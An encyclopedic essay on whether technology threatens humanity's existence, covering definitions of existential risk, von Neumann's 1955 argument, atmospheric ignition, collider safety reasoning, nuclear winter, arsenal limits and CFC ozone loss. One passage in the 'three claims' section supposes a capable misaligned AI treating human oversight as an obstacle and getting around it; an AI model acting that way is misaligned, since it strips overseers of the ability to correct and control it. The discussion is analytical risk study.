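# Is Technology an Existential Threat to Humanity, and Are Robots and AI a Special Case?

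## What it means to call technology an existential threat

An existential threat to humanity is a danger that could kill everyone, or permanently ruin humanity's future even if people survive. After 1945, when the United States built and used the first nuclear weapons, scientists and philosophers began to argue that human inventions could pose such a threat. They have since extended the argument to industrial chemicals, engineered organisms, tiny self-copying machines, robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Some worry about a few inventions, some about technological progress in general, and many now worry most about AI.

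### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the idea by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can get over, a fatal crash is personal and final, and a genocide is final for a whole people. Existential risks are both worldwide and final. Bostrom distinguished them from worldwide harms that humanity could survive, including terrible ones such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

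A global catastrophe harms people worldwide on a vast scale, but humanity can recover from it. Researchers disagree on how large it has to be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, reports one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage and another of 10 percent of the world's population, which today would be over 800 million people. Many writers use the term more loosely and treat extinction as the worst global catastrophe.

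Suppose a disaster killed 80 percent of the world's population. More than six billion people would die, but about 1.6 billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1900, and they could have children and rebuild. If the disaster killed everyone, the additional deaths would be fewer than the first six billion, but there would be no later generations. The British Psychological Society describes a survey in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented these scenarios to members of the British public. Most ranked the death of everyone as the worst outcome. The harder question, which the researchers took from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is whether the step from no disaster to 80 percent dead is worse than the step from 80 percent to 100. Someone who counts only people now alive will pick the first step, while someone who gives much weight to future generations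 may well pick the second.

Killing everyone is also much harder in practice. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone everywhere people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overcome every attempt to understand and respond to the danger. Destroying every large city would not be enough by itself.

Existential risk covers more than extinction because some futures in which humanity survives could be almost as bad. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes two such futures, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several ways to define such outcomes, including by the value that the world loses or by the loss of humanity's potential. All of these definitions require a view of what a good future would be,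 and people disagree about that. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and that most people would not share it. Congress avoided this problem by defining "existential risk" in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) as only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world tyranny would not qualify.

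The wording of the definition matters particularly for AI. Bostrom wrote of the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would still exist if intelligent machines killed all humans and carried on without them. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him explaining that the word is not meant to exclude concern for the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Under the plainer definition above, the death of every human is an existential catastrophe regardless of what outlives them.

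Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb feared that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time.

### Robots, AI and superintelligence

A robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world, with or without advanced AI. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves around, handles objects or positions them. This definition does not require intelligence, so it includes a factory arm that welds the same seam all day.

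AI does not need a body. *Definitions*, in the U.S. Code's chapter on AI, describes it as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that decides who gets a loan, which is only software, fits this description. Superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, could also exist purely as software.

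Bostrom's list of ways humanity might suddenly die out includes both robots and AI. One entry is bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, which would need no more intelligence than bacteria have. Another is a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. The two threats can overlap, since an AI can control robots, but evidence that one is dangerous is not necessarily evidence that the other is.

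### Von Neumann's argument

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early and influential case that technology as a whole had become dangerous. He was a pioneer of game theory and modern computing, had contributed to the hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. That year *Fortune* magazine ran a series about America in 1980, which The Free Press describes as optimistic except for von Neumann's essay. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) argued that the world was entering a crisis, and that accidents and human error were not its cause.

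Von Neumann's argument starts with industry, which had made energy cheaper, machines easier to control and communication faster. He thought that people mostly used these gains to undertake larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish the same work sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities. The economic, political and military units that technology affected therefore kept growing. The size of the Earth limits this growth, and von Neumann judged that technology had reached that limit or very nearly so.

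Reaching the limit removed a safety factor, because there was no new territory left. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial societies could spread into new territory and form larger political units, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. Von Neumann's main example was military. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to withstand a major defeat, and only Russia was still big enough. Modern aircraft and nuclear weapons then made every country too small. Von Neumann wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

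Von Neumann argued that useful and dangerous inventions are largely the same, which makes it hard to keep one kind and give up the other. The more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilize the world. Nuclear physics yields both power stations and bombs. Climate control, which he expected within a few decades, would rest on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare. Governments had tried hard to separate secret military science from open science, but in his experience the separation lasted perhaps five years.

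It follows, on this view, that banning single inventions will not do. Von Neumann gave three reasons:

1. The parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would suppress the dangerous parts.
2. A ban would have to hold worldwide, because a country that broke it could gain a military advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only in a world that had already solved its international problems.
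3. Industrial civilization values invention too much to accept the restraint, unless the disasters that people fear have already happened.

"For progress there is no cure," von Neumann concluded. He thought ending war would be a better solution than prohibition, but doubted that fear of destruction would bring it about. The remaining option he saw was a long series of small, correct decisions, and he took some hope from humanity having come through earlier tests. The computer scientist Bill Joy, by contrast, later called for relinquishment, a deliberate choice not to develop technologies judged too dangerous.

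The point about scale has held up well. The case against bans seems too sweeping, since a ban does not have to stop all progress. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing a whole class of weapons while medicine and biology carry on. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that leading states have run large biological weapons programs in the past and that some may be running them in secret now, which reflects the incentive to cheat that von Neumann had in mind.

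The argument has a larger gap if it is used to show an existential risk. Von Neumann was writing mostly about instability and war between states. An effect can be worldwide without killing everyone, and no step of the essay shows that everyone would die. The essay supports only a danger of global catastrophe. Whether a given technology could do worse depends on technical details that von Neumann did not supply, and in 1955 mostly could not have.

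In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argues that power on this scale also changes what people owe to the future. Earlier ethics dealt with people who shared the same time and place, because human action seemed unable to do lasting harm to nature or distant generations. The effects of modern technology, however, spread, accumulate and can be irreversible. Jonas therefore proposes a new duty, mainly for public policy: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

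### Three claims

People who call technology an existential threat may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together:

- Some technologies could end humanity.
- Technological progress as such makes this likely.
- AI and robots threaten humanity in a way that nothing else does.

That some technologies could end humanity is the weakest claim. A single genuine example would establish it, even an improbable one.

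The claim about progress is much harder to support, because its defenders need to show that continued invention creates dangers faster than it creates protection. A few dangerous inventions would not be enough, since people might manage to control them. Von Neumann came close to making this claim, and Bostrom later proposed a modern version, the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued invention will by default devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. In the claim's favor, natural hazards alone very rarely threaten a species like ours with extinction, so most of the present danger must come from human activity. But technology also protects people. Astronomers can find large asteroids, and Bostrom thought that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one found in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an argument that economic growth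 makes societies better able to pay for safety over the long run.

AI is a special case only if it has some dangerous feature that bombs, gases and germs lack, so studying AI alone cannot settle the question. Showing that AI is the largest risk would not be enough either, since the largest risk could still be of the same kind as the others. The feature usually proposed is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a sufficiently capable misaligned system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and find a way around it. Bombs and welding robots cannot do this, so AI might be a special case even if robots are not.

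One can accept some of these claims without the rest. Von Neumann, an expert on computers, discussed automation alongside nuclear energy and climate control and gave it no special status. Other people fear AI but not technology in general. Strict control of AI might be enough if AI is the only serious threat, but if the danger comes from technological progress itself, controlling AI would leave humanity exposed to whatever people invent next.

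### Four questions for every case

Testing the claims means asking the same four questions about individual technologies. How could the harm reach everyone? Who or what must act to cause it? What limits it? How good is the evidence?

Answering the question of reach requires a mechanism by which harm spreads from the first victims to the last. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a classification along these lines by Avin and colleagues. It sorts severe catastrophes by which critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and how prevention and mitigation fail.

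Technological threats differ in who or what must act to cause them. A disaster could come from a deliberate attack, an accident, a side effect of ordinary business, or a machine acting without anyone's instruction. The cause affects how likely the disaster is. A side effect can happen without anyone wanting it, whereas a deliberate attempt to kill everyone requires people who want that result, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects such groups to be rare.

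Limits can be physical, such as a shortage of fuel or raw material, or they can be defenses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defenses into prevention, which keeps a disaster from starting, response, which keeps it from growing, and resilience, which makes sure that some people live through it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports this scheme.

An asteroid impact, which has nothing to do with technology, is a convenient first test case. A very large asteroid could affect everyone by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests around the world. Nobody has to act for this to happen. The main limit on the threat is that such asteroids seldom hit the Earth, and some scholars think that groups of people would survive even a ten-kilometer one. The evidence is unusually good because craters record past impacts and astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometer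 wide. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate from Ord of about a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century.

Evidence about dangerous technologies is seldom this good. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three difficulties: some events are so rare that there is little record of them, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several dangers that interact in complicated ways. Researchers then rely on the subjective judgment of experts. These judgments are useful, but a measured physical effect, a recorded accident or a successful experiment should count for more than an expert's percentage estimate that has no such evidence behind it.

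## Nuclear weapons: the burning atmosphere and nuclear winter

People have feared that nuclear weapons could end humanity for two separate reasons. The first, during the Second World War, was that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which physicists have since ruled out. Since 1983 the main worry has been that a large nuclear war would set cities on fire, and that the soot could darken and cool the Earth for years. Researchers still disagree about this nuclear winter, which on the worst estimates would starve billions of people.

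### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Such a bomb splits heavy nuclei, which produces enormous heat. Heat can make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy, and almost four fifths of the air is nitrogen, a fairly light element. At the meeting, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might make nitrogen fuse, and whether that fusion might heat the neighboring air enough to keep the reaction going around the world.

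J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, did a first calculation. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the full 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite at the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

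Bethe may have made the matter sound more settled than it was. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition strictly impossible, as *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out. A few months after Trinity, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

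Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller detailed the argument in a classified Los Alamos report in 1946, the year after the test. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces heat, so they compared the two rates in a region of very hot air.

To estimate the gain, they looked at the most dangerous reaction they could find, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, or alpha particle. This reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and they assumed that every fusion released that much. Because they lacked measurements, they assumed in their most pessimistic case that every direct hit between two nitrogen nuclei led to fusion.

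Fast nuclei lose some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away without heating anything nearby.

The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It is in the thousands in relatively cool air and shrinks as the air gets hotter. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, at a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). Since the factor never fell to 1, the reaction should die out at any temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's abstract: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

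The margin of 1.6 applies to conditions far more extreme than any bomb produces. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 meters in radius, because alpha particles would escape from a smaller one and take their energy with them. This would require roughly a hundred million times the energy Trinity released. Electrons in a ball that large would also lose energy in collisions with light, a loss that the figure of 1.6 does not include.

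Later work strengthened the case against ignition. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and the others had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released 50 megatons.

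### Where "three in a million" comes from

Many popular accounts say the Manhattan Project calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. The number comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said that the tests would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan cites the same interview but gives the chance as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as large.

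No known calculation produced either number. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, searched the 1946 report and found no estimate of the probability, or any result from which one could be derived. When Kent asked Bethe about this through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life.

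Compton probably did say something like this, and meant it as the largest risk worth taking to get the bomb during the war. If so, the number may show how large a risk to all of humanity one senior scientist would accept without consulting the public, but it isn't evidence of how likely the atmosphere was to ignite.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Bethe maintained that there had been no chance whatever of ignition. But calculations can contain mistakes, and this matters more when the calculated risk is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much more. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the expert's own argument is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

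P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk the expert calculated, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound. The second term usually makes little difference when the calculated risk is 10 percent, but it can make up nearly all of the total when the calculated risk is one in a billion, because few arguments have a chance of failure that low.

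Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, shows that competent people can get such things wrong. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Ord and colleagues write that the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

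The same laboratory had judged the atmosphere safe from ignition eight years earlier, and the Bravo error was larger than a factor of 1.6. The comparison is less alarming than it looks because the Bravo designers were trying to predict the true yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overstated the danger in the ignition report wherever they were unsure. Even so, they admitted a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way than they had analyzed, which is the kind of omission that later made the Bravo prediction wrong, and they asked for further work.

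Reviews of particle colliders are a better test of the formula, because physicists did attach numbers to them. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", clumps of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Several unlikely conditions would all have to be met, including that the collider could make strangelets and that they lasted long enough to do damage and carried a negative charge. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that positively charged or quickly decaying strangelets would do no harm.

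Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger in 1999. Both relied partly on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should not have survived and astronomers should see more stars exploding. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN concluded from this that the chance of disaster in ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

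Their argument took about thirty steps. Suppose, as Ord and colleagues do, that each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error. The chance of at least one error is then about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows how likely disaster would be if the argument failed, but one can borrow the 1 in 1,000 that Ord and colleagues use in a simpler illustration. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

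P(X) ≈ (0.00000002 × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 0.000003

The result is about three in a million, which is 150 times the published bound and matches Compton's figure only by coincidence. It is a poor estimate of the danger from RHIC, because almost all of it comes from the second term, which rests on two guesses. But it does show that the published bound alone could not justify confidence that the risk was as low as 2 in 100 million.

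The actual reviews contained errors. Kent found that the other group, led by Wit Busza, had at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and said that its theoretical arguments were the real case for safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Using the ages of planets to correct for this, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

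The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN had a better safety case. Critics feared that it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied in 2008 that such a black hole should evaporate at once. They added that if it did not, cosmic rays should already have produced any black holes of a kind dangerous to Earth, and these should have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because the second argument does not depend on the first and can still hold if the first fails, but they wanted more work before CERN relied on it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

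One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. The formula matters where someone has described a mechanism, as they had for atmospheric ignition. But the case against ignition no longer rests on one report. The Oak Ridge measurements and the 1979 analysis support it separately, and weapons designers found it hard to burn even deuterium, which fuses far more easily than nitrogen.

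### From burning cities to famine

Even with atmospheric ignition ruled out, smoke from a nuclear war could kill people far from any target. Blast and heat kill within kilometers of an explosion, and fallout is most dangerous downwind in the first days and weeks, but smoke can travel much farther. Burning cities produce black soot, and a sufficiently intense fire can carry it into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises higher and spreads around the world. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier, harvests fail, and people starve in countries that were not bombed.

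Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan named this "nuclear winter" in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated the effects of several dozen possible wars, with a 5,000-megaton exchange as the standard case. In many of the larger wars, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons aimed at cities could bring months of frost. In a companion article, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

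The crude model behind these temperatures treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column over land, with no winds, seasons or oceans to supply warmth. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986, found much milder cooling, and judged the apocalyptic version of the theory very improbable. But models of that period followed the smoke for only a short time. Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated ten years in 2007 and found that the soot stayed in the atmosphere much longer than earlier work had suggested. In their simulation, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 to 8 °C on average, more than in the last ice age, and the world was still about 4 °C colder after a decade.

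Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how much hunger the cooling would cause in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, five from wars between India and Pakistan and one from a war between the United States and Russia. They then fed the resulting weather into models of the main crops and ocean fisheries, assumed that international food trade had stopped, and estimated how many people each country could keep alive at the end of the second year. Four of the six cases are below.

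| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest simulated war, the calories harvested fall by about 7 percent over the first five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. In every case, famine kills many times more people than the bombs, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war.

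### The dispute about soot

All of these results depend on the amount of soot in the first column of the table. Xia and colleagues took those amounts from earlier estimates and did not simulate the fires themselves. The earlier work estimated how much there is to burn in a city, how much of it turns to soot, and how much of that soot rises high enough to stay up.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged those estimates in 2018. For the smallest war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, they modeled the fireball and the spreading fire before modeling the climate. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model cooled about as much as other groups' models. When they used soot from their own fire simulations, the cities still produced 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather soon removes it. None of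 those simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two sides largely agree about how soot in the stratosphere affects the climate, but disagree about whether the soot would get there.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled a suburban area with too little to burn, and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. Reisner's group answered that more fuel did not change its conclusion. In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that smoke from large city fires needs extra heat to rise into the stratosphere, which it gets when water vapor condenses in the plume. The Los Alamos fire simulations had left out this heat.

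Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere in 2017, and satellites tracked it as sunlight lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometers within two months, so the self-lifting that the theory depends on does occur. But smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, although Sagan had warned that it might rise and disturb the climate of South Asia. Neither case is much like a modern city, full of concrete and plastic, burning after a nuclear explosion. Hiroshima did suffer a firestorm, but it was built largely of wood.

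At Congress's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found large uncertainties, including in how much would burn and how high the smoke would go. It did not give its own estimate of the death toll, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare results. The forecasts in Xia and colleagues' table are therefore conditional. If a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, famine on roughly the scale they forecast is credible, but nobody can yet say how likely a given war is to do so. The Los Alamos result offers limited reassurance because it concerns a small regional war, not one fought with thousands of larger weapons.

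### The weapons that exist

The size of the arsenals limits the damage a nuclear war could do. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. By the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's count, it had about 12,200 in January 2025, with some 9,600 in military stockpiles and the rest awaiting dismantling. Russia and the United States own close to 90 percent of them. The worst famine scenario involves 4,400 weapons, fewer than half of those in military stockpiles.

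Russia and the United States, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, have had no binding caps on them since New START ended on February 5, 2026. This is the first time in more than half a century that they have had none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It had already been failing. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused to take part. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020.

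There was still no replacement in the autumn. On October 20 the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous and urged an early start to talks, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement is welcome, but it does not limit the size of any country's arsenal.

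Somebody has to launch nuclear weapons, but that person may believe the other side has already attacked. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A government's decisions could lead to a nuclear winter even if it never wanted a famine, let alone human extinction.

### Why there would probably be survivors

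Most researchers who have studied the question expect some people to survive even a full-scale nuclear war. Xia and colleagues' worst case leaves about a billion people alive and fed, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The cooling would be uneven, because oceans hold heat and most of the targets and smoke would be in the Northern Hemisphere. In that worst case, Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its people. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study island refuges, also identify New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as likely to keep producing food.

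The soot would also fall out of the atmosphere over roughly a decade, so the cold would be temporary. Survivors could fish, slaughter livestock and eat the animals' feed themselves, switch to hardier crops or grow seaweed. Xia and colleagues included some changes in diet but few new ways of producing food, so their estimate is pessimistic in that respect.

In other respects it may be too hopeful. Farmers in New Zealand depend on imported fuel, machinery and medicines. Soot in the stratosphere would damage the ozone layer, so more harmful ultraviolet light would reach the ground as the sky cleared. Hungry countries might fight over the remaining food and supplies. Any of these problems could greatly reduce the billion survivors, but to cause extinction they would also have to kill everyone in remote fishing villages and sheep stations, on islands thousands of kilometers apart. A misaligned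 AI that controlled the missiles but had no other weapon would face the same obstacle.

Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. In the largest war, about 80 percent of the world's people would have no food, which is close to the hypothetical disaster in which civilization has a chance to rebuild. Survivors would still have books, scrap metal, seeds and people who know how to farm, so recovery seems more likely than not. But no society has ever had to recover from a loss on that scale, and we cannot tell from climate models whether one would. On this evidence, nuclear war is a possible global catastrophe of the worst kind, and an existential risk mainly because the survivors might never rebuild.

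## Industrial gases: ozone loss and climate change

Industrial gases can harm the whole world without a deliberate act like launching a nuclear weapon, because the damage builds up as a side effect of useful products. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide, mostly from coal, oil and gas, warms the planet. Governments have ended nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering, but the warming continues. Bostrom treats dangers like these, in which many small harms add up, as a separate type of vulnerability.

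### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 to make refrigerators safer. Earlier models ran on gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs are not poisonous in ordinary use, do not burn and hardly react with anything.

This stability turned out to be the problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

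Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured a CFC in the air from Britain to Antarctica, but saw no hazard. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists in California, worked out where the gas would end up and published a paper in 1974 warning that it could destroy ozone. In his 1995 *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland recalled sending an early copy of the paper to Paul Crutzen in Stockholm, who had already shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar way. The United States and a few other countries soon banned most CFC sprays, but world production continued.

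The first clear sign of severe damage came in 1985, when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this. The models of the time included the two reactions above but left out the clouds that form in the extremely cold Antarctic winter air. A ring of wind called the polar vortex traps this cold air, and reactions on the cloud particles let chlorine and bromine destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026). As with the Castle Bravo bomb, the experts understood the basic theory but missed a process that made the result much worse.

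The ozone loss could have been worse. Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, the world might have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

### The world without the Montreal Protocol

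In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Braun (2023) reports in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* that nearly 99 percent of ozone-destroying chemicals are now banned.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world without the treaty, in which production of these chemicals keeps growing by 3 percent a year and reaches about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. In the simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The Antarctic hole lasts all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years, as the air there becomes cold enough for the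 same cloud chemistry. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

Paul Young and colleagues later added the effect on plants, which grow less and absorb less carbon dioxide under strong ultraviolet light. With the same 3 percent growth, the ozone layer collapses worldwide by the 2040s, according to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*. By the end of the century, plants and soils hold 580 billion tonnes less carbon, and the world is about 2.5 °C warmer than it would otherwise be. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and account for 1.7 °C of this. The other 0.8 °C comes from the damaged plants and is less certain. The team's paper, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 1.0 °C.

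This would have been a global catastrophe, with far more skin cancer and blindness and with damage to crops and sea life, but it is much less clear that it would have killed everyone. People could cover up, stay indoors at midday and grow food under glass, and neither team set out to estimate how many would survive. Both teams also assumed people would keep making more CFCs every year, even as the damage became obvious. Young hoped the world would never have let it go that far.

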